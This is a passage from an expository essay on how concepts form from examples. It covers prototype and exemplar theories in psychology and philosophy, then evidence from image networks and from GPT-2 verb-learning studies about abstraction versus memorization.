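Hampton and Jönsson's *Typicality and Compositionality* describes a more flexible account that Hampton proposed. People first pool the features of both concepts. A feature's importance in the combination is roughly a weighted average of its importance in each part, except that a feature people consider necessary for either part usually stays necessary. People then remove conflicts, since a pet fish can't be both warm and cuddly like a pet and cold and slimy like a fish. Finally, they add what they know about the combination itself. For example, people say that pet birds live in cages, though neither pets nor birds typically do. A guppy can therefore match the resulting "pet fish" prototype better than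 it matches "pet" or "fish".

If people combine concepts by pooling their features, they should also sometimes make a logical mistake. Suppose an item needs two of three features to belong to A, two of three others to belong to B, and four of the six to belong to both. An item with three A features and one B feature then qualifies as "an A that is also a B" without being a B. Hampton found this pattern when he asked 36 people to classify 43 activities. Four weeks later, they said that 54 per cent of the activities they had called sports but not games belonged to both categories. In another example, from *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton, 2024), 54 per cent of one group said that a lift is a vehicle, but 82 per cent of another group said that it is a machine that is also a vehicle.

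These mistakes are good evidence that people often pool features, but they don't resolve Fodor and Lepore's objection. The idea that pet birds live in cages comes from knowledge of pet birds, not from the concepts "pet" and "bird". Hampton and Jönsson accept this and say that general knowledge also helps determine a complex concept's content.

Stored examples can help in the same way, but only with familiar combinations. In the instance theory of semantics, "pet fish" would retrieve stored sentences about goldfish in bowls. If no stored sentence contains both words, almost nothing is retrieved. Hampton and Jönsson note that nobody had proposed a detailed exemplar model of how concepts combine.

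Fodor and Lepore give the example of pet fish that live in Armenia and have recently swallowed their owners. Nobody has met such a fish, and they say that the concept has no prototype. Laurence and Margolis are less sure, because a fish that can swallow a person must be large, so a white shark would be a better example than a goldfish. This is a good reply, but it relies on reasoning about sizes rather than on blending memories of pets and fish. When Hampton asked people to imagine a bird that was also a kitchen utensil, some of their answers also relied on reasoning rather than blended memories. One person suggested training a woodpecker to whisk eggs, and noted that it would need no electricity but would be unhygienic.

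People also know that every pet fish is a fish, which doesn't follow from pooling features. Hampton and Jönsson reply that people can keep the two prototypes whole and join them with "and". Anyone told that something is "a flug which is also a loki" can then infer that it is a flug, without knowing what either word means. Similarly, they suggest that people understand "not a cat" by using the prototype of a cat but looking for things unlike it. This would explain how people combine prototypes logically, but it relies on "and" and "not", which are not averages of anything.

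### Better and worse even numbers

Typicality ratings were the main evidence that everyday concepts are prototypes rather than definitions. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman examined whether concepts with well-known definitions produce the same kind of ratings. The concepts they tested were "even number", "odd number", "female" and "plane geometry figure".

People rated 8 as a better example of an even number than 34, and were also quicker to confirm that it is even. When Armstrong and her colleagues asked directly whether a number can be more or less even, everyone said no, but people still tended to rate 8 as the better example. Typicality ratings therefore can't show that a concept such as "fruit" lacks a definition, because people also rate some even numbers as better examples than others, and "even number" has a definition.

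Laurence and Margolis suggest that typicality ratings often reflect how many of a category's usual signs something has. Someone can use grey hair and glasses to recognise a grandmother while knowing that a grandmother is any woman with a grandchild. So people may have a prototype for a category without thinking that it determines what belongs. Hampton, a long-standing defender of prototypes, agrees that typicality is weak evidence of whether a concept has a definition. Theft, for instance, has a legal definition, but some thefts are more typical than others.

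A better test is whether membership itself changes with similarity. Hampton reports that when researchers gradually replaced a church's features with those of an art gallery, people became steadily less likely to call it a church and more likely to call it a gallery. But people were reluctant to put an imaginary mixture of two animals in either category. People also treat a whale as more typical of fish than its membership would suggest, and a seahorse as less typical. Similarity therefore seems to explain membership better for buildings and furniture than for animals.

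However, people sometimes misapply even the clearest definitions. *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) reports that educated adults sometimes called 798 odd and often rejected triangles with three unequal sides. They made these mistakes even without time pressure and when they could state the rule. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Gary Lupyan, the psychologist who ran the experiments, suggests that human brains may not be well equipped for purely rule-based problems.

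Two of the three digits in 798 are odd, so its resemblance to odd numbers may mislead even someone who knows the rule. But calling 798 odd is a mistake only because the rule determines the right answer. Lupyan's results are therefore evidence about how people apply the definition of "even", and they don't suggest that the word lacks one.

### Which features count?

All the models of blending start with a list of features. In 1972 the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that similarity means almost nothing without some way to choose the features. If a world contained only an apple, a pear and a lawnmower, and belonging to any group of these things counted as a property, the apple and the pear would share two properties, because both belong to the group of just those two and to the group of all three. But the pear and the lawnmower would also share two. In a world of n things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻²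 such properties, so no two things are more alike than any other two.

Things are similar only in particular respects, and these depend on who is comparing them. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, an onlooker may compare the bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination.

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin, a co-creator of the context model, argued in 1985 that people use their theories of how the world works to decide which features are relevant. Someone who sees a guest jump into a swimming pool fully clothed may conclude that the guest is drunk, even if they have never seen a drunk person do this before. The behaviour is relevant because being drunk would explain it.

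Not every choice of features requires a theory, though. *Theories, Constraints, and Cognition* (Medin and Thau, 1992) gives the example of a rat that eats contaminated food in the morning, then drinks some water, sees a cat and hears rattling dustbin lids before falling ill. The rat could blame any of these, but it learns to avoid the taste and smell of the food, and would find it very hard to connect the illness with something it saw. The rat presumably has no theory of food poisoning, so an inherited bias must select the relevant features instead.

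Learning can also determine which features count, so a learner who gets feedback doesn't need to know the right attention weights in advance. John Kruschke's 1992 exemplar model, ALCOVE, shifts attention away from features that lead to wrong answers. Hampton describes related work by Robert Goldstone, who found that learning categories can make people better at seeing differences in the features that matter.

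This only partly answers Murphy and Medin. Adjusting weights can't add a feature that isn't on the list, and the observer at the pool reaches a conclusion without any feedback. Error may not fully explain attention either. Schlegelmilch, Wills and von Helversen write in *A Cognitive Category-Learning Model of Rule Abstraction, Attention Learning, and Contextual Modulation* that eye-tracking studies show people keep changing which features they look at after they stop making mistakes.

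Lance Rips tried to show in 1989 that people don't classify things just by similarity. He described a round object three inches across, bigger than a quarter (a US coin about an inch across) but smaller than an ordinary pizza. People tended to say it was more similar to a quarter. But when Rips asked others which it was more likely to be, most chose the pizza. Pizzas can be almost any size, while quarters are all the same size.

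This is a problem for a model that compares the object only with two averages. But a blend can also record variation, as Galton's composites did. Suppose pizzas average 12 inches across with a standard deviation of 3 inches, and quarters average 1 inch with a standard deviation of 0.01. The object is then 3 standard deviations from the average pizza and 200 from the average quarter, so a model that fits a bell curve to each category would also choose the pizza. People still need other knowledge when they have seen few examples. Someone who has seen only three identical quarters and three identical pizzas can't tell from them that pizzas vary more, but may infer it from knowing how people make each one.

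Rips's findings have also been hard to repeat. In 1994 Edward Smith and Steven Sloman found that people's judgments of similarity and classification differed only when they had to think aloud. Rips had reported that people still classified a bird as a bird after an accident made it look like an insect, but in a later study most students said such a bird had become an insect. People can use causal knowledge to override appearances, but they don't always do so.

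Similarity affects even experts' judgments. Hampton describes a 1991 study in which Lee Brooks and colleagues showed labelled slides of skin diseases to doctors and later asked them to diagnose new cases. The doctors had learned rules for diagnosis, but a new case's resemblance to one they had recently seen still influenced their answers.

### Beyond the range of the examples

Suppose a bus fare is $2 for one stop, $4 for two and $6 for three. Someone who sees the pattern can work out that ten stops cost $20. But no weighted average of the remembered fares can be more than $6.

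The same problem arises when people sort things into categories. Suppose someone learns that small dark shapes belong to category B, while small light shapes and large dark shapes belong to A. A large light shape differs from each kind of shape in A by one feature and from the shapes in B by two, so similarity favours putting it in A. But the person could notice that making a small dark shape lighter changes its category, and infer that making a large dark shape lighter does too, which would put the large light shape in B.

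Nolan Conaway and Kenneth Kurtz tested people on a more detailed version of this problem in 2017. About 31 per cent of participants in one experiment and 45 per cent in another put the new items in B. The standard exemplar model can't explain why anyone would do this consistently. Suppose a person remembers one example of each of the three kinds. If a mismatch in size multiplies similarity by s and a mismatch in shade multiplies it by t, the probability of answering B is

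P(B) = st / (st + s + t)

If s and t are both 0.3, the probability is about 0.13. Neither s nor t can be greater than 1, so the probability can't exceed one third, whatever the attention weights. Most participants nevertheless chose A, so these results don't show that everyone looks for a rule.

Concepts that depend on relations are also hard to explain as blends of examples. Someone can be a guest on Friday and a host on Saturday without changing in height, hair or manners. An average of all the guests a person has met would look like an ordinary person, because a guest is defined by their relation to a host.

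The relation "larger than" shows the difficulty more exactly. Suppose a learner sees the pairs (2, 1) and (10, 9) with the label "first is larger", and (1, 2) and (9, 10) with the label "second is larger". The next pair is (100, 99). If both numbers get equal attention, this pair is as far from (10, 9) as from (9, 10), because 90 + 90 = 91 + 89. It is also the same distance from (2, 1) as from (1, 2), and the same distance from the average of each category. Neither the exemplar model nor the prototype model therefore has any basis for choosing a category. Giving one number more attention doesn't help, because (100, 99) and (99, 100) would then fall into the same category.

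A defender of blending can add the relation "larger than" to the list of features, as Hintzman does with "greater than". Both models would then classify (100, 99) correctly, but blending would not explain where that concept comes from.

The best example of a category may also lie outside the range of examples a person has seen. Rein, Goldwater and Markman, in *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?*, study categories in which people consider an ideal member the most typical. An ideal winter coat, for example, might be warmer and lighter than any coat its owner has worn. In 2006 Aniket Kittur and colleagues taught people a new relational concept and found that their ratings of how good an example was depended only on its closeness to the ideal, while their ratings of how typical it was depended on both the ideal and the average.

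### Mistaking a vine for a snake

A memory records how someone classified a thing, even if that classification was wrong. Laurence and Margolis imagine Jane mistaking a vine for a snake in the jungle. On an exemplar model, if she stores the vine under "snake", she becomes slightly more likely to call the next vine a snake. If the concept applied to whatever she sorted under it, the vine would be a snake and she could never misclassify anything.

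A large enough memory can correct some mistakes. If Jane mistakes one vine for a snake, it has little influence among a hundred real snakes, and someone may later tell her what she saw. But this doesn't help when most of the examples are wrong, or when everyone makes the same mistake. The blend would then preserve the error, and averaging more examples would only make it more stable.

The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam proposed that the standard for applying a word correctly lies outside the speaker's mind. On this view, "snake" refers to the kind of animal that speakers have been in contact with when using the word, whatever they believe about it. This explains how two people who associate different symptoms with measles can disagree about the same disease. If the word meant whatever matched each person's memories, they might be talking about different illnesses.

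However, contact with cats isn't enough to make "cat" refer only to cats, because someone who has met many cats has also met many mammals and living things. A blend might help, because the animals a person has heard others call cats share much more than mammals in general do. The remembered examples would then help pick out the kind the word refers to, and that kind would determine whether later uses are correct.

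Hampton argues that the standard for correct use differs between concepts. Biology shows that snakes aren't slimy, but someone who thinks they are can still be thinking about snakes. Laws define crimes, and astronomers redefined "planet" by a vote in 2006. The meanings of everyday words depend mostly on how people use them, while a private category, such as one person's way of grouping wines, may depend only on that person. In 2015 the High Court in London considered whether bridge is a sport, a question no scientific discovery could have settled. A blend of past uses is much more likely to capture what makes a use correct for "sport" than for "snake".

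### Adding rules and knowledge to examples

Dual theories divide a concept into a prototype, which helps people identify things quickly, and a core, which determines what really belongs. For "grandmother", the prototype might include grey hair and the core would be "a woman who has a grandchild". The core also explains why 34 is as even as 8, and it can combine logically with other cores. But when Hampton interviewed people about eight categories, only half had features that provided a necessary rule, and people couldn't say which ones. Laurence and Margolis therefore object that dual theories bring back the problems of the definitional view.

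Other theorists add causal knowledge to the prototype. The prototype could record that a bird's wings allow it to fly, rather than just list its features. Hampton and Jönsson still call this a prototype, because it describes typical members and leaves the boundary vague. Adding causal knowledge helps explain why some features matter more than others and how people reason about new combinations. But the causal links also need explaining, since averaging examples can show that wings and flight go together without showing that wings make flight possible.

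Some learning models combine rules with memories. RULEX searches for a simple rule and stores exceptions to it, while ATRIUM learns when to rely on rules and when to rely on remembered examples. According to Schlegelmilch and colleagues, ATRIUM starts with rules of a set form and learns to adjust them. With their own model, CAL, they try to explain where the rules come from.

CAL learns from contrasts as well as similarities. When it learns that a dark shape belongs to B, it also becomes more likely to put very different shades in A. This can produce the rule "dark means B and light means A". If the rule fails for large shapes, CAL can keep it for small ones and reverse it for large ones, which puts the large light shape in B. Schlegelmilch and colleagues suggest that people differ in how much they rely on such rules rather than memory, and that instructions to look for a rule can change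 this. CAL still needs to start with size and shade as separate features.

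## Do neural networks form categories by abstracting from examples?

CAL and the other models of sorting described so far start with features a researcher chose, such as size and shade. An image network starts with the brightness and colour of single pixels and has to learn its own features, so it is a better test of how much a learner can abstract from examples.

### From pixels to features

Pixels are a poor guide to what a picture shows. A cat seen from the front may share fewer pixels with the same cat seen from behind than with a dog seen from the front. Researchers call differences such as position, size and rotation nuisance variables.

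A convolutional network, the kind that dominated image recognition in the 2010s, processes an image by repeating a few simple steps. A filter, which is a small grid of weights, moves across the image and produces a high number wherever the image matches a certain pattern, such as a vertical edge. The network then replaces negative numbers with zero. A pooling step keeps only the highest number in each small neighbourhood, which discards the pattern's exact position. The next layer applies new filters to the results and can combine edges into corners, which later layers can combine into shapes.

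Suppose an image is a row of six pixels, with 1 for bright and 0 for dark. One filter subtracts a pixel's two neighbours from the pixel itself, which picks out thin lines. Another adds two adjacent pixels and subtracts 1, which picks out thick lines. For simplicity, pooling covers the whole row.

| Image | Pixels | Thin-line feature | Thick-line feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin line on the left | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 |
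| Thin line on the right | 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Thick line on the left | 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first thin line differs from the thick line in one pixel and from the other thin line in two, so comparing pixels groups it with the thick line. In the learned features, the two thin lines are identical. Averaging the two thin lines' pixels gives a pair of faint lines, which belongs to neither category, while averaging their features gives the features of a thin line. Galton avoided this problem in his portraits by lining up the eyes by hand.

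A real network learns its filters from training images instead of having a person write them. The network predicts a label for each image, and a procedure called backpropagation changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many images, the network has filters that help tell the labels apart.

### From examples to a category and back

The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), calls this process "transformational abstraction" and argues that it reconciles Locke with Berkeley and Hume. On his account, the general idea of a triangle is a region in the space of learned features, where the network's layers have brought triangles of very different shapes close together. The region covers every kind of triangle but isn't itself a triangle with particular side lengths. Berkeley's objection to Locke's triangle assumes that the idea is a picture,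 so it doesn't apply here.

Buckner treats abstraction as a matter of degree. For a given range of tasks, one format is more abstract than another if it tolerates more of the variation that a learner must overcome to succeed at those tasks.

Berkeley and Hume needed a way for the mind to find suitable examples to stand for a whole class. Buckner proposes running the transformations in reverse, so that a point in the triangle region produces a particular triangle with a definite size and position. By 2015 a network could draw new chairs, including chairs halfway between two it had learned.

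A network that classifies images well can't necessarily generate them, because pooling discards information and simply reversing the classification steps leaves visible errors, such as checkerboard patterns. Buckner acknowledges that researchers correct these errors by adding assumptions about what images usually look like or by training extra layers to generate images.

Neural networks also depart from Locke's account, in which we form a category from examples by leaving details out. Buckner cites a 2016 finding that details such as an object's position are easier to recover from a network's deepest layers than from the pixels. The network seems to rearrange much of this information so that it no longer interferes with sorting, which helps explain how it is possible to go back from a category to examples.

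Some of Buckner's evidence is now out of date. In 2018 he reported that the best networks found between 50 and 70 per cent of the chairs in a standard set of photographs. He also proposed that the networks model the visual cortex of mammals in outline, but admitted that a network could confidently mislabel an image after changes that people can barely see.

His 2024 book, *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, extends the argument to memory, imagination, attention and social understanding. In it, he defends a form of empiricism in which the mind has no innate ideas but several innate, general-purpose faculties. In *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Rushing and Herrmann (2025) think the book shows that machine learning can inform philosophy. They complain that Buckner never states his central proposal precisely enough for researchers to derive predictions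 from it, and that he writes almost nothing about the standard theory of when learning is possible.

*Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a 2024 conference commentary on the book, objects to what Buckner says about Hume. It argues that a network that produces a picture of a bell from the category "bell" does what a person does when asked to imagine one, but that this doesn't explain why the thought of a bell makes someone think of food. Hume's theory of the mind depends on that kind of association. The objection is sound, but it doesn't affect Buckner's account of general ideas, which only requires going from a category, such as "triangle", to an example of it.

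### The regress

At the start of the twentieth century, the German philosopher Edmund Husserl raised a form of the circularity objection that critics now direct at neural networks. A red triangle resembles a red square in one respect and a green triangle in another, and saying which respect already requires a concept such as "red". If the likeness is instead defined by its resemblance to other likenesses the learner has met, those must also be alike in some respect, and so on without end. Critics say that adding layers to a network doesn't help, because each layer only groups similarities among similarities. In their view, the network ends up with something triangle-like, but it would need a separate system of symbols to have the concept of a triangle, which people can combine with "not", "all" and "the same".

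Learning from labels answers part of this. Suppose a network has one input for redness and one for triangularity, and someone labels the figures by shape. Training pushes the weight on redness towards zero and keeps the weight on triangularity. If the labels follow colour, the opposite happens. Figures count as alike when the differences between them don't change the output. The network can calculate that output without first representing the respect in which the figures are alike, so the regress stops at the weights and the pixels.

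But the labels come from people who already have the category, so its origin remains unexplained. A network can also learn without a labeller, by predicting a hidden part of a picture and checking its guess against the full picture. If the visible half of a figure is red, the rest is probably red too, and two sloping sides help predict where they will meet. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) counts a pattern as real if some description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts the data clearly better than chance. A network can find such a pattern without starting from the concept it is supposed to learn.

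The pattern a network learns may not be one that people have a word for. Freeborn argues that networks often capture real regularities, but usually in fragments that work locally and don't match the natural variables of the subject. A network could predict pictures of triangles well by using many partial regularities, none of which is the concept "triangle". The designer still chooses what the network must predict and how to measure its errors.

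The critics' point about logic is harder to answer with an image classifier, because it outputs a label and can't express "no chair has ever been in this room". Buckner doesn't claim that it can. He aims to explain how an individual represents categories, and leaves aside concepts that have shared standards of correctness.

The commentary on his book argues that networks need a separate symbolic system to go further, because they have done poorly at combining concepts. In one 2023 study, people judged that only 22 per cent of the pictures made by the image generator DALL-E 2 matched descriptions of simple relations, such as one thing touching another. But DALL-E 2 was an early system, and *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) reports that networks have since combined familiar parts in new ways after training on data that symbolic systems produced. It suggests that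 symbols describe the problem a network has to solve, but that the mechanism that solves it need not contain any. Networks would then not need a separate symbolic part, though much of the structure in their training data would still come from symbols.

### Class means in a learned space

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that the last layer of a classifier comes to resemble a prototype model. They kept training networks that had stopped making errors on the training images. The features of each class gathered more and more tightly around the class's mean. The means moved until they were equally far from their common centre and from one another, so the means of three classes would form an equilateral triangle. The weights that produce each class's score lined up with that class's mean.

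Some algebra shows why the network then chooses the nearest mean. Let h be the last-layer features of a new image and m the mean of one class, both measured from the common centre. The squared distance between them is

|h − m|² = |h|² − 2(h · m) + |m|²

Here h · m means multiplying the two lists feature by feature and adding up the results. The first term is the same for every class. The last term is too, because the means are equally far from the centre. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the highest h · m. The network's last layer calculates the same kind of sum for each class, so if its weights are proportional to the means and it has no bias towards any class, it must choose the class with the nearest mean.

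Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, confirmed the pattern in fairly small networks on four image datasets. The share of training images on which the network's classification differed from that of the nearest-mean rule fell from about 90 per cent to below 0.1 per cent. But as the features gathered around the mean, the correlations between units became less consistent from one half of a class's images to the other, so the members of a class did not become alike in every way.

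On harder tasks, the gathering is far from complete. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports the ratio of variation within classes to variation between them. This ratio is about 0.0001 for handwritten digits but more than 1 for a difficult set of photographs, where members of a class remain widely scattered. For such tasks, a single mean only roughly describes what the network has learned about a class.

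Most of the categorization happens in the earlier layers. Take the black and white counters, which no prototype model with one average per category could classify. Category A contained small white (00) and large black (11) counters, and B contained the other two kinds. Let x and y be the two digits, and suppose one unit calculates max(0, 1 − x − y) and another calculates max(0, x + y − 1). The first responds only to 00 and the second only to 11. If the next layer adds the two units together, both counters in A get a 1 and both in B get a 0. Each category now has its own average, and every member lies exactly on it.

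The final step here is prototype matching, but it succeeds only because the earlier steps changed the representations being averaged. In psychologists' prototype models, the experimenter supplies the features, so evidence for class means in a network is not evidence for those models. Examples of the same class also begin to cluster before the final step. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives a law for simplified networks in which the variation within classes, relative to the variation between them, shrinks by a constant factor from layer to layer.

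A flexible enough network could also group things that have nothing in common. In 2017 researchers showed that ordinary image networks could learn random labels for their training images. A tight cluster around a mean therefore doesn't prove that the network has abstracted anything.

### A rule and its exceptions

Many tasks require both abstraction and memory. English speakers can form "jumped" by a rule, but they have to remember "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) reduces this combination to a problem that can be solved mathematically.

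Each example in their model is a long list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. For most examples, a hidden rule sets the label according to whether a weighted sum of its numbers is positive. For the remaining fraction, ε, the label is random, so the learner can only memorize these "facts". The learner sees all the examples mixed together, and must then apply the rule to new examples and recall the random labels.

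A learner that uses a single weighted sum can't do both well. Farné and colleagues compared it with kernel regression, which is equivalent to a very wide network whose first layer stays fixed. Its answer to a new example x is

f(x) = w₁K(x, x₁) + w₂K(x, x₂) + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the training examples, K measures similarity and training sets the weights w. This is close to an exemplar model, except that the weights can be negative. For this problem, any of the similarity measures they studied behaves like

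K = ar + br²

where r is close to 0 for unrelated examples and 1 for identical ones. A new example has a tiny r with every stored example, so r² practically vanishes. The first part of K then determines the answer by pooling slight evidence from all the examples, which recovers the rule. A training example has an r of 1 with itself, so the second part gives its own label extra influence. Raising the exponent in MINERVA 2 similarly favours exact matches.

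Farné and colleagues calculated the best balance for a learner that minimises squared error:

b/a = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

The ratio is about 0.94 when a tenth of the labels are random and about 5.3 when half are. At this ratio, the learner recalls every fact and applies the rule as well as any learner of this type can. In one case with a tenth of the labels random, it got 20.8 per cent of new examples wrong, compared with 20.1 per cent for an ideal method. If b is too small, the learner must forget some facts to apply the rule this well, and if b is too large, the learner recalls every fact but applies the rule less accurately.

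They also tried real photographs. Of the 6,144 training pictures, 1,228 were cars with random labels, which served as the facts. The rule was to tell cats from dogs. With fixed random features, the version that was best at sorting new cats and dogs got many of the car labels wrong. When a four-layer network learned its own features, the version that was best at sorting cats and dogs still got every car label right.

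So one network can abstract and memorise without a separate store for each. The experiment doesn't show how training achieves this, or that the number of layers is responsible. Mislabelled cats and dogs would be a harder test, because cars look very different from both, which may make their labels easier to store without disturbing the rule.

### Networks trained on false labels

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, put false labels on members of the categories the network was supposed to learn. In one experiment they gave each picture of a handwritten digit an 80 per cent chance of receiving a random label. Some random labels were correct by chance, so about 72 per cent of all the labels were false. They trained a network to reproduce these labels, and it then classified only 34 per cent of new digits correctly.

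They next examined the activity in the network's hidden layers instead of its answers. For each label, they found the main directions in which the activity varied, then assigned each new picture to the label whose directions best fitted its activity. Although this method used the same false labels, it classified more than 80 per cent of new digits correctly from the later layers. For pictures of clothing, accuracy rose from 25 to about 75 per cent. The simpler method of choosing the nearest class mean worked about as well overall.

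Averaging helps to explain how false labels can lead to right answers. Of the pictures labelled "3", about 28 per cent are threes, and each of the other nine digits makes up about 8 per cent. This is the same as 20 per cent threes plus 8 per cent of each of the ten digits. If the false labels have not greatly changed how a layer responds to each digit, the equal part is the same in every class mean. It therefore cancels out when the means are compared, much as individual peculiarities faded when Galton blended portraits of criminals. What remains is a fainter version of the true difference between the digits.

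This averaging could also work on raw pixels, so the network may not account for all of the method's success. Ketha and Ramaswamy therefore applied their method to the pixels as a baseline, and it often did better on the hidden layers than on the pixels. Even though most of the training labels were false, training had produced features that made the true categories easier to identify.

When every label was random, each class contained the same mixture of digits, so averaging could not recover the digit categories. But when Ketha and Ramaswamy used the true labels to read the last hidden layer of that network, they correctly classified 95 per cent of new digits. The true labels supplied the categories, so the result shows only that the layer had kept the information needed to tell the digits apart.

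## Do language models learn general patterns or particular examples?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text. Like the image networks that learned random labels, language models have enough weights to memorise a great deal. Ambridge therefore sees them as possible models of learning from stored examples. But they also handle sentences nobody has written before, so they must do more than repeat their training text.

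In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) asked whether language models learn general patterns or particular examples first, and compared two theories of how children learn language. One theory is that children memorise how people use particular verbs and only later notice what the verbs have in common. The other is that they learn general patterns early and the details of each verb afterwards.

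### Which comes first in GPT-2?

Jian and Manning examined GPT-2 small at 450 points in its training. GPT-2 is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens when predicting the next one.

They mainly compared 35 verbs such as "give" and "sell", which take a recipient after "to", with 36 verbs of motion such as "go" and "walk", which take a destination. They cut real sentences off after "to the", recorded the probability GPT-2 assigned to every possible next token, and averaged these probabilities over each verb's sentences.

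To compare two verbs, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two verbs' sets of probabilities and M is the average of P and Q, the divergence is

D(P, Q) = H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q)) / 2

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed. Averaging two different predictions gives a more uncertain one, and D measures the increase. D is 0 if the predictions are identical and about 0.69 if they have no tokens in common.

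For example, suppose the only possible next words are "family" and "airport". Their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 after "give", 0.7 and 0.3 after "sell", 0.3 and 0.7 after "walk", and 0.1 and 0.9 after "go". The divergence between "give" and "sell" is about 0.03, and the divergence between "give" and "go" is about 0.37.

Jian and Manning took verb-specific learning to have begun when verbs in the same class start to diverge from one another, and class learning to have begun when a verb's divergences from verbs in the other class are reliably larger than those from verbs in its own. They checked the difference in size with a Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the ranking of the divergences.

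The recipient and motion classes separated 50 training steps before the verbs within them began to diverge. In two smaller classes, one with verbs like "speak" and the other with verbs like "spray", both changes began at the same time. Verbs in the same class kept diverging until training ended at step 400,000. Jian and Manning conclude that GPT-2 learns abstractions first. They saw the same behaviour in three training runs. However, 50 steps is the smallest lead they could have detected, because Stanford CRFM, which trained the models, saved a copy only every 50 steps at this stage.

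GPT-2 also learned grammatical patterns for whole groups of verbs at once, though it learned them later for some groups than for others. It learned relative clauses such as "the person that Optimus spoke with" at about training step 950 for verbs like "speak" and at about step 1,900 for verbs like "give".

The training text might have caused this order. To check, Jian and Manning built a simple learner that counts which words follow each verb. As its counts grew, the recipient verbs first moved apart and then came together, and the two classes separated only after that.

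### Memorising learners that seem to abstract

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) replied in *Exemplars in Disguise* that a learner with no abstractions can show the same order as GPT-2. They simulated learners that estimate what follows each verb only from that verb's uses, so what they learn about "give" doesn't affect what they predict for "sell".

The simulations used a vocabulary of 1,000 words and two classes of verbs, one with 35 verbs and the other with 36. Each verb had 50 preferred next words. It shared some of these with every other verb and some only with verbs in its class. The rest were mostly unique to it.

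The first learner has no random noise. Its estimate for each verb moves smoothly from complete ignorance to the truth:

estimate = (1 − α) × uniform + α × true probabilities

"Uniform" gives every word the same probability, and α rises from near 0 to 1 as learning proceeds. Houghton and Kapatsinski count class learning as beginning when at least 10 per cent of the verbs pass the ranking test, and verb-specific learning as beginning when the average divergence within classes stays above 0.01 for three measurements in a row.

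They ran this learner 5,400 times, varying how much the verbs had in common and how uneven their preferences were. Class learning came first in 85 per cent of runs and verb-specific learning in 12 per cent. In the other 3 per cent, neither began.

The four verbs in the earlier example show why. The table gives their divergences early in learning and at the end.

| Pair | Early (α = 0.1) | Fully learned (α = 1) |
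|---|---|---|
| "give" and "sell" (same class) | 0.0002 | 0.032 |
| "give" and "walk" (different classes) | 0.0018 | 0.205 |
| "give" and "go" (different classes) | 0.0032 | 0.368 |

Early on, all the divergences are tiny, but their order is already correct. The ranking test ignores size, so with about 35 verbs in each class it can detect the classes almost immediately. The divergence between "give" and "sell" doesn't reach 0.01 until α is about 0.65. Class learning therefore seems to come first because its test depends only on the order of the divergences, while the test for verb-specific learning requires a divergence of a certain size.

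Jian and Manning used a cut-off of 0.01 for relative clauses but did not state one for the verb classes. The problem remains without a stated cut-off, because finding where a curve starts to rise still requires a rise large enough to notice.

The second learner sees words drawn at random from each verb's true probabilities. After n words, its estimate for a particular next word is

P(word) = (count + k) / (n + 1000k)

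The number k works like k imaginary sightings of every word, so a larger k makes the learner respond less to each real sighting. If two verbs from the same class have each appeared once, followed by different words, their divergence is about 0.06 when k is 0.01, well above the cut-off, but about 0.0002 when k is 1. The table shows how often each kind of learning came first.

| k | Class first | Verb-specific first | Tie | Neither began |
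|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 98.9% | 0% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98.3% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 40.3% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 70.3% | 17.0% | 9.9% | 2.8% |

When some verbs were more frequent than others, as in real text, the switch came at a k of about 3 to 5. Jian and Manning's counting learner used a k of 0.5, but its vocabulary and data were different, so the values are not directly comparable. A difference in smoothing could still explain the contrast they found between that learner and GPT-2.

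Houghton and Kapatsinski's reply shows that the order of learning is not enough to establish abstraction. It doesn't show that GPT-2 memorises each verb separately, and they don't claim that it does. They suggest that GPT-2 may resemble a learner with a large k. Citing Kapatsinski's *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling* (2026), they report that GPT-2 relies more on evidence from other contexts when it has seen few examples in the current one, and that this evens out chance variation in the early data. They don't consider such pooling evidence of abstraction in itself. But their simulated learners can't pool evidence across verbs, and a defender of Jian and Manning could argue that abstraction in a network consists of pooling similar cases.

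Houghton and Kapatsinski also question whether a network's knowledge of individual verbs is separate from its knowledge of verb classes. One thing that distinguishes "give" is that recipients follow it, and "sell" shares this property. Learning about "give" therefore includes learning about its class, and it may make no sense to ask which the network learned first. Researchers could still test whether teaching a network something new about "give" changes its predictions for "sell", which would not happen if the network only memorised examples.

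Mistakes may be better evidence than the order of learning. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) examined the internal representations of transformers as they learned an artificial grammar. The models learned the most abstract patterns first, applied them too widely and later corrected themselves. A learner that kept every item separate would not be expected to over-generalise in this way.

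### What a model stores and what it reads

A language model can generalise from information stored in its weights during training and from examples in its prompt, the text it receives. The weights normally stay fixed when people use the model, and it doesn't need to change them to use examples in the prompt. Medin and Schaffer's volunteers were in a similar position when they could see the training cards on the table.

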